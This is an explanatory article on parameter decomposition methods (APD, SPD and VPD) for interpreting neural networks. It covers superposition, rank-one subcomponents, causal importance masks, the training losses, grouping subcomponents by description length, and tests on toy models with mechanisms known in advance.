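# Parameter decomposition for interpreting transformers and convolutional networks

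## What does it mean to split a network's parameters into components?

Parameter decomposition is a family of methods in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse engineer the algorithms neural networks learn. A network's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. These methods rewrite the parameters as a sum of simpler components, chosen so that the network needs only a few of them for any single input. Researchers hope that each component does one identifiable job.

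This line of work began with *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025), which introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) and tested it on toy models, small networks whose workings the researchers had good reason to think they already knew. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a method (SPD) that is more stable and needs less compute. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) used a third version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), to decompose a small language model. All three methods start from a trained network, called the target model, and look for a more informative way to write its existing weights.

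### Weights, activations and a three-feature example

Each layer of a network takes in a list of numbers and outputs another. These intermediate lists, called activations, change with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training. Most of the weights are in matrices. A weight matrix $W$ multiplies an activation vector $x$ to give $Wx$. A nonlinear function usually follows, because applying several matrices in a row is equivalent to applying a single matrix. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero.

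The simplest weight matrices have rank one. Such a matrix is the outer product $uv^\top$ of two vectors, and it maps an input $x$ to $(v \cdot x)\,u$. The output is a multiple of $u$ set by how far $x$ points along $v$, so the matrix reads from the direction $v$ and writes to the direction $u$. Every other matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices, and its rank is the smallest number needed.

Take this 2-by-3 matrix:

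$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1 & -0.5 & -0.5\\ 0 & 0.87 & -0.87\end{pmatrix}$$

It takes three numbers, each giving the strength of one feature (a property of the input, such as a curved edge in a picture), and compresses them into two. An input with only feature 1 present, (1, 0, 0), becomes the first column, (1, 0). Feature 2 alone becomes the second column, (-0.5, 0.87), and feature 3 alone becomes the third, (-0.5, -0.87). The columns point 120 degrees apart.

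A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, so the three overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses the word superposition for storing more features than a layer has dimensions. Its toy network has to reproduce its input after multiplying it by $W$, then by the transpose $W^\top$, adding a constant (a bias), and applying a ReLU. With the three-feature matrix and a bias of zero, the two multiplications turn the input (1, 0, 0) into (1, -0.5, -0.5). The two negative numbers are interference from the overlapping directions. The ReLU sets them to zero, so the output matches the input.

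Recovery is worse when two features occur together. The input (1, 1, 0) comes back as roughly (0.5, 0.5, 0), with each feature at half strength. Overlap therefore helps only if features are sparse, meaning rarely present. When Elhage and colleagues trained a model with five dense features and two dimensions, it represented the two most important features on perpendicular axes and dropped the rest. With sparser features, it stored extra ones, which were no longer all perpendicular. Recovery also depends on the nonlinearity. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two sparse features sharing a single dimension. As the features become rarer, a ReLU readout recovers both almost perfectly, but any linear readout leaves at least half the variance of each unexplained. It is less clear how much of this applies to large networks, and Elhage and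 colleagues were very unsure what to generalise from their toy models.

The three-feature matrix splits naturally into its columns:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&-0.5&0\\0&0.87&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0&-0.5\\0&0&-0.87\end{pmatrix}$$

Each term has rank one and maps a single input feature to that feature's direction. Braun and colleagues treat such column matrices as the toy model's ground-truth mechanisms, which a good method should find. On the input (1, 0, 0), deleting the second and third terms from both $W$ and its transpose leaves the output at (1, 0, 0). Partly deleting them also leaves the output unchanged. With the second term at 30 percent strength, the interference on feature 2 shrinks from -0.5 to -0.15, and the ReLU still removes it.

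Singular value decomposition, the textbook way to break a matrix into rank-one pieces, cannot find these three. It requires the reading directions to be perpendicular to one another, and the writing directions likewise, so it never yields more pieces than the rank of the matrix, which here is two. For this $W$ the two pieces are simply its rows:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.5&-0.5\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0.87&-0.87\end{pmatrix}$$

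Feature 2 now needs both pieces, one to write the -0.5 and the other to write the 0.87, and so does feature 3. The choice of rows is also nearly arbitrary, because with the exact value $\sqrt{3}/2$ in place of 0.87, the two singular values are equal and any rotated pair of axes would work equally well. Bushnaq and colleagues still offer singular value decomposition as an analogy for VPD, except that VPD allows more pieces than the rank and selects them by their effect on the rest of the network, including its nonlinearities.

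A network's weights can be listed as one long vector, and the space of all such vectors is called parameter space. A parameter component is a vector in this space, and the components add up to the target model's vector. A subcomponent is a rank-one piece of a single weight matrix, which becomes a vector in parameter space when the entries for every other matrix are set to zero. Several subcomponents, from one layer or many, can add up to a single component.

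### Which decomposition is the right one?

Any weight matrix has infinitely many decompositions. As *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) points out, the weights alone do not specify which pieces correspond to mechanisms that the model exercises on its data. Braun and colleagues proposed three aims to narrow the choice:

- **Faithfulness:** the components should sum to the parameters of the target model. This is stricter than matching its behaviour, since different weights can produce the same behaviour. (The name parameter faithfulness keeps it apart from a second kind, which comes up below.)
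- **Minimality:** each input should need as few components as possible to reproduce the model's output.
- **Simplicity:** each component should involve as little computational machinery as possible, which in APD means few layers and low rank.

A decomposition should be faithful to the network, use few components on each input, and have simple components, because without any one of these aims a useless decomposition could qualify. A neuron-by-neuron account of a network is perfectly faithful, but it is needlessly long, and many neurons respond to several unrelated features. Treating the whole network as one component is faithful and uses a single component on every input, so only the simplicity requirement rules it out. The aims can also conflict, so the methods minimise a weighted sum with a term for each.

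They are based on the minimum description length principle, the idea that the best account of some data is the shortest one. Braun and colleagues apply it to describing which parts of the network mattered for each input, and by how much. Suppose a network has 1,024 rank-one components and recording the contribution of each takes 8 bits. A full list takes 8,192 bits per input. If only five components contribute, listing only those five takes 90 bits, with 10 bits to identify each component and 8 to record its contribution.

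The same bookkeeping shows when pieces belong together. Two rank-one pieces active on the same input cost 36 bits as separate entries but 26 as one rank-two component, because one name covers both. When only one of the two is active, the merged entry wastes 8 bits. Merging thus pays if the pieces usually occur together. In general the cost of an input is

$$k\,\log_2 C+\alpha R,$$

where $C$ is the number of components, $k$ the number active on that input, $R$ their total rank across all layers, and $\alpha$ the bits spent on each contribution. The first term rewards minimality and the second simplicity.

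This is a stand-in for what researchers want to measure. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that a short description of the weights an input uses isn't necessarily a short description of the computation those weights perform, and that there is still no principled, general measure of a component's computational simplicity.

### The assumption that mechanisms add up

Braun and colleagues explain what they mean by a mechanism using the example of a network that has learned that the sky is blue. The weights that store this fact may be spread across many neurons in several layers, but they argue that a single vector in parameter space still implements it. Changing the weights along that vector changes the output on inputs that require the fact, while deleting the vector doesn't affect the output on other inputs.

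To split a network's parameters into mechanisms is to assume that the mechanisms sum to the network's weights and that, on any given input, one can remove the unused mechanisms, wholly or partly and in any combination, without changing the output. Braun and colleagues call these two assumptions together parameter linearity.

The words "in any combination" exclude decompositions that only appear to explain the target model. For example, suppose the components are expert networks, each trained from scratch on one of the target's tasks, plus a last component equal to the target's weights minus the sum of the experts' weights. These components sum correctly and each input needs only one expert, but the experts have nothing to do with how the target works. Removing all the supposedly unused components at once would not reveal the problem, but removing some of them only partly would wreck the output.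 By 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues listed preserving the output under every combination of full and partial removals as a separate aim, called mechanistic faithfulness.

Braun and colleagues say that whether real networks meet the assumption is an empirical question. They cite some support for it from their own toy models, which approximately satisfy it, and from theoretical constructions in which a network computes more functions than it has neurons by adding together the weights for each function.

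Parameter decomposition also rests on a more basic assumption, that a trained network has separable mechanisms at all. Bushnaq and colleagues assume this because a network without distinct parts doing different things on different inputs could not be decomposed into functional units. They add in a footnote that one would first have to accept, philosophically, that such mechanisms exist outside toy models. The assumption has some support, since inputs do leave parts of the weights idle, for instance when the activation vector is perpendicular to the directions a matrix reads from, or when a ReLU outputs zero. But this does not show that the network has a set of reusable parts, and only that would justify the approach.

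### Why weights rather than activations?

Most work in mechanistic interpretability has started from activations. Its main tool is sparse dictionary learning, which collects many activation vectors and learns a large dictionary of directions (latents), so that a few of them can rebuild any one vector. A sparse autoencoder does this for the activations at one place in the network. A transcoder is a wide, sparsely active replacement for a layer that learns to imitate the layer's input-output behaviour. Bushnaq and colleagues credit these methods with significant advances in understanding what networks represent, but have doubts about how well they explain the way networks compute those representations.

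One doubt is whether parameter decomposition avoids feature splitting, in which a broad latent tends to break up into narrower ones as a dictionary grows, with no clear stopping point. Braun and colleagues consider a layer that performs a single linear map on a $d$-dimensional space. A transcoder can keep improving its score by adding more specialised latents, although the layer does only one thing. They argue that a parameter decomposition would settle on one $d$-dimensional component, since extra components would stop the sum from matching the weights. Bushnaq and colleagues rely more on mechanistic faithfulness. If a method split one mechanism into many overlapping pieces and marked only one as needed, switching the others back on would make the layer's output too large and turn it in the wrong direction. This argument seems stronger, because a leftover term can make the pieces sum correctly,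 as the expert networks show.

The other doubt is that a substitute layer may produce the right outputs through a different computation from the original layer's. A transcoder is wider than the layer it replaces and often uses a different nonlinearity, so it can represent computations that the original could not. As a result, an engineer who wants to change one behaviour learns little about which weights to edit, and an explanation fitted on one kind of data may fail on another. By contrast, any combination of parameter components is a possible setting of the original network's weights.

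*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) adds that dictionary methods often leave the geometry of the learned features unexplained. Braun and colleagues give the example of a latent for Einstein that points in nearly the same direction as latents for physics and for Germany. They suspect this is because the network applies its physics-related mechanisms to anything pointing in that direction, but their paper does not test this explanation.

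Interpreting a network still requires studying its activations. *Weights Read and Write Features* argues that the components found by parameter decomposition are not explicitly tied to the features the model operates on, and proposes decomposing weights and activations together.

### Transformers and convolutional layers

Splitting parameters into components works on any architecture without adaptation, since every architecture has parameters. Braun and colleagues also expected parameter decomposition as a whole to need no adaptation, but deciding which components an input uses is harder in transformers and convolutional networks because of how they apply their weights.

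A transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token position has a vector, called the residual stream, that runs through the whole network. Each layer takes this vector as input, computes something and adds the result back. Attention layers move information between positions. Each one contains several heads, and each head uses a query matrix and a key matrix to turn the vector at every position into a query and a key. The dot product of one position's query with another's key gives a score. In a language model that predicts the next token, the softmax function converts the scores for the current and earlier positions into proportions that sum to one. The head uses these as weights to average the values, which a third matrix computes at each position, and an output matrix writes the result into the residual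 stream. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers then process each position separately. One matrix widens the vector, a nonlinear function transforms it, and a second matrix returns it to its original size.

The language model in the VPD paper has four blocks, each with one attention layer of six heads and one MLP layer. Its residual stream is 768 numbers wide. Each block has six weight matrices: query, key, value, output and two for the MLP. That makes 24 in total, not counting the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and back. The model handles up to 512 tokens at a time and applies all 24 matrices at every token.

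A convolutional layer does something similar with images. Its basic unit is a filter, a small grid of weights, say 3 by 3. The layer places the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products to get one number. It repeats this across the image, and the results form a new grid called a feature map. A 3-by-3 filter fits in 900 positions on a 32-by-32 image. If the image has three colour channels, each filter has 27 weights, so a layer of 16 filters amounts to a 16-by-27 matrix that multiplies each of the 900 patches.

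The toy network with three features receives one vector per input and passes it through $W$ once, so we can expect one answer about which components each input uses. Suppose the same $W$ is instead applied to a text of three tokens, where the first token carries feature 1, the second feature 2 and the third feature 3. The text as a whole needs all three components, so a method that decided once per input could remove none of them, even though two of the three are unnecessary at each position. The problem is worse for longer texts and larger images, where almost any component is likely to be needed somewhere. We therefore need a separate answer for every token position or image coordinate. In a transformer, these answers depend on each other, because the key computed at the fifth token can affect what the fiftieth attends to, so removing a component at one position may change the output at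 another.

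## How are the components found, and how is it decided which ones an input uses?

For a network that receives one vector per input, we don't know in advance what the components are or which ones each input uses, and each answer depends on the other. A set of components is good only if every input needs few of them, but we can't tell which components an input needs until we have a set to choose from.

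APD and SPD therefore learn both together by gradient descent, the procedure used to train ordinary networks. Gradient descent requires a loss, a number that gets smaller as the components get closer to meeting the aims. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes with each adjustable number, and each training step moves those numbers slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The target model stays fixed throughout.

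### APD: ranking components by their gradients

In APD, every component has an entry for each weight in each layer of the target model. The faithfulness loss is the squared difference between the target's parameters $\theta$ and the sum of the components $P_1,\dots,P_C$. For each input $x$, APD runs the network twice.

The first run uses the target model unchanged. APD computes the gradient of each output with respect to every weight and turns these gradients into an attribution for each component, which estimates how strongly the output depends on it:

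$$A_c(x)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{o=1}^{d}\Big(\sum_{i}\frac{\partial f_o(x,\theta)}{\partial\theta_i}\,P_{c,i}\Big)^2}$$

Here $f_o$ is one of the network's $d$ outputs and $i$ runs over all the weights. The inner sum multiplies each entry of the component by the output's sensitivity to that weight, which gives a linear estimate of how much deleting the component would change the output. Taking the root mean square over the outputs keeps opposite changes from cancelling. Braun and colleagues use an estimate because a direct check would need a separate run for every combination of deletions, and 20 components already have more than a million combinations.

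With the three-feature matrix $W$ and the input (1, 0, 0), the network $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top Wx)$ has negative values at outputs 2 and 3 before the ReLU, so small changes to the weights have no effect on those outputs and their gradients are zero. Output 1 depends only on the first column of $W$. The formula therefore gives the second and third columns an attribution of zero and the first about 1.15. This ranks the columns correctly, but the formula overestimates the effect of deleting the first column. Its linear estimate is that output 1 drops by 2, while the real drop is 1. The estimate is off because the network applies $W$ twice, which makes output 1 grow with the square of the column's length.

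The second run keeps only the $k$ components with the largest attributions. APD adds them up into a new parameter vector $\kappa(x)$, and the minimality loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{minimality}}=D\big(f(x,\theta),\,f(x,\kappa(x))\big),$$

where $D$ measures the distance between two outputs, for example their mean squared difference. Training thus pushes the selected components to do by themselves what the whole network does on that input.

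Matching outputs may not be enough, because the selected components could reach the right output through a different computation than the original network's. In some experiments, Braun and colleagues therefore also matched some of the activations inside the network. Matching all of them would be a mistake if theories of superposition are right. These theories predict that unused components add a little noise that a later nonlinearity filters out, so a run without those components should lack that noise. How much to match is still an open problem.

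APD also has to keep each component simple. Ideally it would penalise the total rank of the active components, but rank is a whole number and has no useful gradient. The rank of a matrix equals the number of its nonzero singular values, which are the strengths of the pieces in its singular value decomposition. Braun and colleagues penalise these strengths instead:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{simplicity}}=\sum_{c}s_c(x)\sum_{l,m}|\lambda_{c,l,m}|^{p},\qquad 0<p<1$$

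Here $\lambda_{c,l,m}$ is the $m$-th singular value of component $c$ in layer $l$, and $s_c(x)$ is 1 for the selected components and 0 for the others. The inner sum is a power of the Schatten norm. An exponent below 1 makes the penalty smaller when strength is concentrated in few directions. With $p=0.5$, singular values of 1 and 0 give a penalty of 1, while 0.5 and 0.5 give about 1.41. Recomputing every singular value at every step would be slow, so APD writes each component's matrices as sums of outer products $uv^\top$ and uses the length of $u$ times the length of $v$ in place of each singular value.

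The full loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{faithfulness}}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{minimality}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{simplicity}}$, where the researcher picks $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

### Memory, the choice of k and unreliable attributions

APD works only on toy models, partly because each component needs as much memory as the target model. For the four-block language model described earlier, one component would need about 28 million numbers (excluding the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and back), and ten thousand components would need 280 billion. A network may have nearly as many mechanisms as parameters, so Braun and colleagues estimate that memory could, in the worst case, grow roughly as the square of the parameter count. Most of this memory is probably wasted, since they expect components to have low rank or to sit in a few layers.

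The researcher must also choose $k$ in advance, and no value is obviously right for a real network. The choice is awkward even in a toy network. Braun and colleagues trained one on 100 input features, each present 1 percent of the time, so an input contains one feature on average. APD applies the limit to a whole batch, so $k$ is the average number of active components per input, and some inputs can use more than others. They set $k$ to 1.28, which gave a batch of 256 inputs about 328 places for active components, so almost no batch had more features than places. APD then used the spare places to spread the computation for some features over several components. With $k=1$ it did this less, but more components handled two features each.

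Selecting the top $k$ also makes training unstable, as Bushnaq and colleagues argue in the SPD paper. A component outside the selection gets no gradient from the second run, so that run can't correct the mistake if APD wrongly left the component out. Braun and colleagues tried penalising the attributions directly instead of fixing $k$, but this did not work as well in early trials, for reasons they don't know.

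The attributions can also be badly wrong. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, but deleting a component is a large change. Braun and colleagues give the example of a saturated softmax, in which one score is so far ahead that small changes to it barely matter. Suppose an attention head gives two positions scores of 10 and 0, so that the softmax gives the first position a weight of 0.99995. If one component supplies the whole score of 10, the estimate from the gradient is that deleting it would lower this weight by about 0.0005. Deleting it would actually make both scores 0 and lower the weight to 0.5, a change about a thousand times larger. An error like this can keep an essential component out of the top $k$, and the second run then trains the wrong components to produce the output.

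### SPD: testing by random removal

SPD replaces full-size components with rank-one subcomponents. It writes each weight matrix $W^l$ as

$$W^l\approx\sum_c u_c^l\,(v_c^l)^\top,$$

with possibly more terms than the rank of the matrix, so that it can represent mechanisms in superposition. In a 768-by-768 matrix a subcomponent takes 1,536 numbers, compared with 589,824 for the matrix itself. As every piece has rank one and sits in one matrix, SPD needs no simplicity loss.

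It also drops $k$ and the attributions. Instead, it gives each subcomponent a causal importance $g_c^l(x)$ between 0 and 1 on each input, the fraction of the subcomponent that must remain to preserve the output. A subcomponent with importance 1 must stay whole, one with importance 0.95 can lose up to 5 percent, and one with importance 0 can lose any amount.

SPD checks these values by multiplying each subcomponent by a mask,

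$$m_c^l=g_c^l(x)+\big(1-g_c^l(x)\big)\,r_c^l,$$

where $r_c^l$ is a number between 0 and 1. The mask can then fall anywhere between $g$ and 1. The masked subcomponents add up to new matrices $W'^{\,l}(x,r)=\sum_c m_c^l\,u_c^l(v_c^l)^\top$, and the causal importances are right only if

$$f\big(x\mid W'(x,r)\big)\approx f(x\mid W)\quad\text{for every } r.$$

If the subcomponents of the earlier three-feature matrix are its columns, only the first column matters for the input (1, 0, 0), so the causal importances are 1, 0 and 0. The first mask must then be 1, and the other two are random numbers, say 0.4 and 0.7. Without masks, the values before the ReLU are (1, -0.5, -0.5). Applying the masks to both $W$ and its transpose changes them to (1, -0.2, -0.35). The ReLU sets the negative values to zero in both cases, so the output is still (1, 0, 0). Any other masks between 0 and 1 on the last two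 columns would give the same output.

Suppose that features 1 and 2 are both present but the second column still has a causal importance of 0. The target's output on (1, 1, 0) is (0.5, 0.5, 0). With a mask of 0.4 on the second column, the output becomes (0.8, 0, 0). Because this differs from the target's output, training would raise that column's causal importance on such inputs.

The condition applies to sets of subcomponents, so it sometimes gives a different answer than removing a single subcomponent would. Two subcomponents may cancel each other, so that removing both does no harm but removing either one does. In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues count both as important. If either of two subcomponents could do the same job alone, at least one must have a causal importance of 1, even though removing only that one would not harm the output. The definition does not determine which one.

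### Where the causal importances come from

Measuring causal importance directly would again take too many runs, so SPD trains a causal importance function to predict it. In the toy-model experiments, every subcomponent has its own small network. The network's only input is a reading of how strongly the subcomponent's reading direction matches the incoming activations, $h_c^l=v_c^l\cdot a^l(x)$. For the three columns of $W$ and the input (1, 0, 0), the readings are 1, 0 and 0. The network passes the reading through one hidden layer, which has 16 neurons in most of the experiments, and SPD clips the result to lie between 0 and 1. Clipping allows values of exactly 0 and 1, which an ordinary sigmoid function approaches but never reaches.

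Predictions below 0 or above 1 get no gradient when they are clipped, so SPD gives the flat parts of the clipping function a slope of 0.01. This let masks drop slightly below zero. In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues found that negative masks made training unstable and caused some of the spurious splitting of subcomponents that SPD had shown when its sparsity penalty was high. Their version stops masks at zero but still passes a small gradient.

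A function that takes only a single reading as input can't predict whether a later layer will make the subcomponent's effect irrelevant. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledged in the SPD paper that some subcomponents may therefore look active when they needn't be, and later versions for sequences use functions that take input from more of the network. In dictionary methods, a powerful encoder raises the suspicion that the encoder, rather than the network, finds the feature. Bushnaq and colleagues consider this less of a problem for SPD, which should work with any way of predicting causal importance. That seems reasonable because SPD tests each prediction by removing parts of the network, though the quality of the test depends on which masks it tries.

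### What each loss is for

SPD trains the subcomponents and the causal importance functions on four losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPD}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{faithfulness}}+\beta_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{stochastic}}+\beta_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{layerwise}}+\beta_3\mathcal{L}_{\text{importance}}$$

The faithfulness loss compares the subcomponents with the target's weights:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{faithfulness}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{l}\Big\|W^l-\sum_c u_c^l(v_c^l)^\top\Big\|^2,$$

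where $N$ is the number of parameters and the double bars mean summing the squares of all the entries. Without this loss, the subcomponents could add up to a different network that happens to give the same outputs. The match is never perfect in practice. VPD therefore treats whatever is left over in each matrix as an extra piece and fixes its causal importance at zero. All the pieces then sum exactly to the target, and the masks can remove any share of the leftover, so training penalises useful computation that remains in it.

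The stochastic reconstruction loss tests the causal importances. Nobody can try every possible $r$, so SPD draws $S$ random sets of values, each value uniformly from 0 to 1, and averages the resulting errors:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{stochastic}}=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}D\big(f(x\mid W'(x,r^{(s)})),\,f(x\mid W)\big)$$

One set per step was enough because training runs for many thousands of steps. Without any reconstruction loss, SPD could set every causal importance to zero and split the weights into any components that sum to the original weights.

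Random masks have advantages over deleting everything marked unimportant. They test partial removals, which would expose the unrelated expert networks described earlier. In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues also note that training on a single fixed mask for each set of causal importances could easily give almost perfect reconstruction without capturing any more of the target's computation. Because a random mask is almost never exactly zero, even a subcomponent with a causal importance of zero keeps receiving gradients. Random draws can still miss rare harmful combinations, so VPD adds masks chosen to do as much damage as possible.

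Masking every matrix at once makes the stochastic loss noisy. The layerwise reconstruction loss masks one of the $L$ matrices at a time and leaves the rest as they are:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{layerwise}}=\frac{1}{LS}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{s=1}^{S}D\big(f(x\mid W^1,\dots,W'^{\,l}(x,r^{(s)}),\dots,W^L),\,f(x\mid W)\big)$$

The layerwise loss still measures the error at the network's final output. If the subcomponents sum to the target's weights, this loss is a special case of the stochastic one, with $r=1$ everywhere except in one matrix, so adding it shouldn't change the best solution much, but it does help to find that solution. Bushnaq and colleagues report in the VPD paper that the two losses together work better than either alone, because they cover more kinds of removal. The layerwise loss takes an extra run for every matrix, which would be 24 per step in their language model. VPD instead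 draws a random number of matrices each time and masks only those.

If SPD used only these three losses, it could set every causal importance to 1. All the masks would then be 1 and reconstruction would be perfect, but the result would reveal nothing about what an input uses. The importance loss removes this way out by charging for every value above zero:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{importance}}=\sum_{l}\sum_{c}|g_c^l(x)|^{p},\qquad p>0$$

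This loss also leads SPD to prefer one split of the weights over another. The three-feature matrix can be split into its columns or into its rows, and singular value decomposition gives the rows. If each feature appears alone once, the columns need one subcomponent per input, for a total of 3. With the rows, feature 1 needs one subcomponent but features 2 and 3 need both at full strength, for a total of 5. On the input (0, 1, 0), for example, a mask of 0.4 on the second row changes the output from (0, 1, 0) to about (0, 0.37, 0.13).

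The exponent $p$ can be larger here than in dictionary learning. With $p=2$, a sparse autoencoder could lower its penalty by splitting a feature of strength 1 into two of strength 0.5, since 0.25 + 0.25 is less than 1. Splitting an important subcomponent wouldn't lower the penalty in SPD, because both halves would need a causal importance of about 1 and the penalty would double. Small values of $p$ come closer to counting the active subcomponents, but large ones are easier to optimise, so VPD lowers $p$ from 2 to 0.4 during training.

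APD's simplicity loss gets smaller when a component's weights shrink. This made some of APD's components too weak, and others had to make up the difference for the sum to match the original network's weights. SPD's importance loss also avoids this problem, because it penalises the causal importances and not the size of the weights.

### One training step

Putting this together, with $S=1$, a step of SPD goes as follows:

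1. Draw a batch of inputs, run the target model on it, and record the outputs and the activations entering each weight matrix.
2. Compute the faithfulness loss from the weights alone.
3. Take each subcomponent's reading of the recorded activations, predict its causal importance on every input, and compute the importance loss.
4. Draw the random numbers $r$, turn them into masks and run the network with all its matrices masked. The distance from the recorded outputs is the stochastic loss.
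5. Run the network once more for each matrix, masking only that one, to get the layerwise loss.
6. Add up the four losses with their weights, and use the gradient to update the subcomponents and the causal importance functions.

Gradients can pass through the random masks because SPD draws $r$ separately, then computes the mask $m$ from $r$ and the causal importance $g$. If $r=0.4$, raising $g$ by 0.01 raises $m$ by 0.006. So if weakening a subcomponent makes the output worse, the reconstruction losses push its $g$ up. The importance loss always pushes $g$ down, and training settles where the two balance.

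That balance depends on $\beta_3$. If it is too small, many subcomponents stay active on an input that needs only one. If it is too large, the causal importances of even essential subcomponents fall below 1 and the reconstruction gets worse. A value just above zero should be enough when there is no noise and unused mechanisms have no effect on the output, but in real networks with superposition, unused mechanisms add small errors. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest several checks in the SPD paper: some causal importances should reach 1 on most inputs, the unmasked sum should perform as well as the target, and the method should recover any mechanisms that the researcher already knows or has deliberately inserted.

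The SPD paper calls $\beta_3$ much more forgiving than APD's $k$, and it does let the number of active subcomponents vary freely from input to input. But the VPD paper lists $\beta_3$ among the settings that are most sensitive and most often need tuning, so SPD has made the choice easier, but it still has to be made.

### Grouping subcomponents into components

A subcomponent has rank one and belongs to one matrix, but a mechanism may need a higher rank or span several layers. For example, a layer that copies a two-dimensional vector unchanged has a matrix of rank two. SPD has to split this matrix into at least two subcomponents, and infinitely many pairs would work equally well. The two subcomponents in such a pair are needed on the same inputs and their sum is the copying mechanism, but neither has a meaning on its own. In the toy models, researchers could group subcomponents by eye because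 they already knew the mechanisms.

For other networks, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced an automatic method in the VPD paper. It looks for the grouping with the shortest description, using the same bookkeeping as before but adding up the cost over a whole dataset:

$$\text{cost}=\sum_{i=1}^{C}s_i\,(\log_2 C+\alpha\,r_i)$$

Here $C$ is the number of groups, $r_i$ is the total rank of group $i$ (the number of subcomponents in it), and $s_i$ is the number of inputs on which the group is important. In a language model, each token position counts as an input. The method treats a subcomponent as important if its causal importance exceeds 0.01, and a group as important if any of its subcomponents is.

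The logarithm measures how much information it takes to name the active groups to someone who already has the full list, which matters for explaining many inputs with the same set of groups. The term with $\alpha$ measures the information needed to describe the matrices themselves, which matters for understanding one input in isolation.

Suppose that groups $i$ and $j$ are important together on $b$ inputs. When $C$ is large, merging them changes the cost by approximately

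$$-\,b\log_2 C+\alpha\big[r_i(s_j-b)+r_j(s_i-b)\big].$$

The first term is the number of bits saved on names, and the second is the number wasted. With 1,024 groups and $\alpha=8$, suppose two subcomponents are each important on 100 inputs. If both are important on 70 of the same inputs, merging them saves 700 bits and wastes 480, so it is worthwhile. If they share only 50, merging saves 500 bits and wastes 800. Merging breaks even at an overlap of about 62 percent. A researcher can also choose $\alpha$ by first deciding how often two subcomponents should coincide before they count as one. At $\alpha=0$ everything merges back into the original network, while a very large $\alpha$ keeps nearly all the subcomponents separate.

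The procedure starts with every subcomponent in its own group and ranks all possible mergers by their effect on the cost. Always choosing the best merger could leave it stuck with a poor grouping, so it chooses at random, with probability falling exponentially down the ranking. About 63 percent of the choices come from the top five. Merging continues until one group remains, and the procedure then keeps the groups from the point at which further mergers began to raise the cost.

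Because the method groups pieces afterwards, it can overstate how often a component is needed. If one can remove the members of a group in any combination, one can also remove the whole group, but the converse doesn't hold. For example, two pieces that cancel each other are each important separately, even on inputs where their sum does nothing.

Grouping also can't fix a subcomponent that contains too much, which can happen because two unrelated mechanisms sometimes fit into one rank-one matrix. The importance loss doesn't favor separating them, because one piece active on 400 inputs adds as much to the loss as two pieces active on 200 each. VPD therefore adds another penalty, which multiplies the number of active inputs by roughly its base-2 logarithm. This penalty is about 3,460 for the single piece and about 3,060 in total for the two separate ones, so splitting lowers it. Bushnaq and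 colleagues chose this form largely by trial and error and aren't confident that it is the best.

The importance loss also still favors mechanisms confined to a single layer. A mechanism spread over three matrices needs at least three subcomponents, and the loss penalizes each of them, while the same computation in one matrix might need only one. APD has a similar bias because it adds up ranks across layers. There is little evidence yet of how well the grouping method works on real networks. Bushnaq and colleagues found most subcomponents of their language model interpretable without grouping and rarely used it in their analyses.

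## Does the method recover mechanisms that are known in advance?

A decomposition can reach a low loss and still be wrong about how a network works. Nobody can check this directly in a real network, because its mechanisms are unknown. Researchers therefore first test the methods on toy models, where they can work out the expected mechanisms beforehand and compare the components with them. All the toy models in this section take one vector per input. Later sections cover a small transformer with a known circuit and the toy models built for L3D, a gradient-based method.

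### What makes a mechanism known

Researchers can be most certain of a mechanism when they build it themselves. Braun and colleagues set the weights of one network by hand, so they knew which weights served which function. Bushnaq and colleagues inserted an identity matrix, which copies its input unchanged, into the middle of another network. In the remaining cases, training produced the weights, and the researchers had to argue from the task and the architecture what the mechanisms should be.

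For the toy model of superposition, the expected mechanisms are single-column matrices like those in the three-feature example. These do well on faithfulness, minimality and simplicity, which is why Braun and colleagues call them reasonable candidates for the ground truth. (Strictly, each mechanism also includes one entry of the bias. APD and SPD leave the biases whole and treat them as an extra component that is always active.)

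This argument relies on the same three aims that APD optimises. If APD finds the columns, we learn that gradient descent can reach a solution that does well on those aims, which is useful to know because the loss has several conflicting terms. We still don't know whether the aims identify the right parts of a network when we have no independent idea of what those parts are.

### Superposition with five and forty features

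Both methods were tested on two trained versions of this model, one with 5 features in 2 dimensions and one with 40 features in 10. Each feature is present 5 percent of the time, with a strength between 0 and 1. In the smaller network, the columns of $W$ form a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. If the columns had length 1, a single active feature at strength 1 would add 0.31 to the outputs of its two neighbours before the ReLU, so the network needs a negative bias to push those outputs below zero. The expected decomposition has 5 rank-one matrices for the smaller network and 40 for the larger, each holding one column of $W$.

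Two scores measure how close a decomposition comes. The mean max cosine similarity (MMCS) compares directions. For each column $j$ of $W$, it finds the component whose own column $j$ points most nearly the same way, takes the cosine of the angle between the two, and averages over the $m$ features:

$$\text{MMCS}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\max_c\frac{P_{c,:,j}\cdot W_{:,j}}{\|P_{c,:,j}\|\,\|W_{:,j}\|}$$

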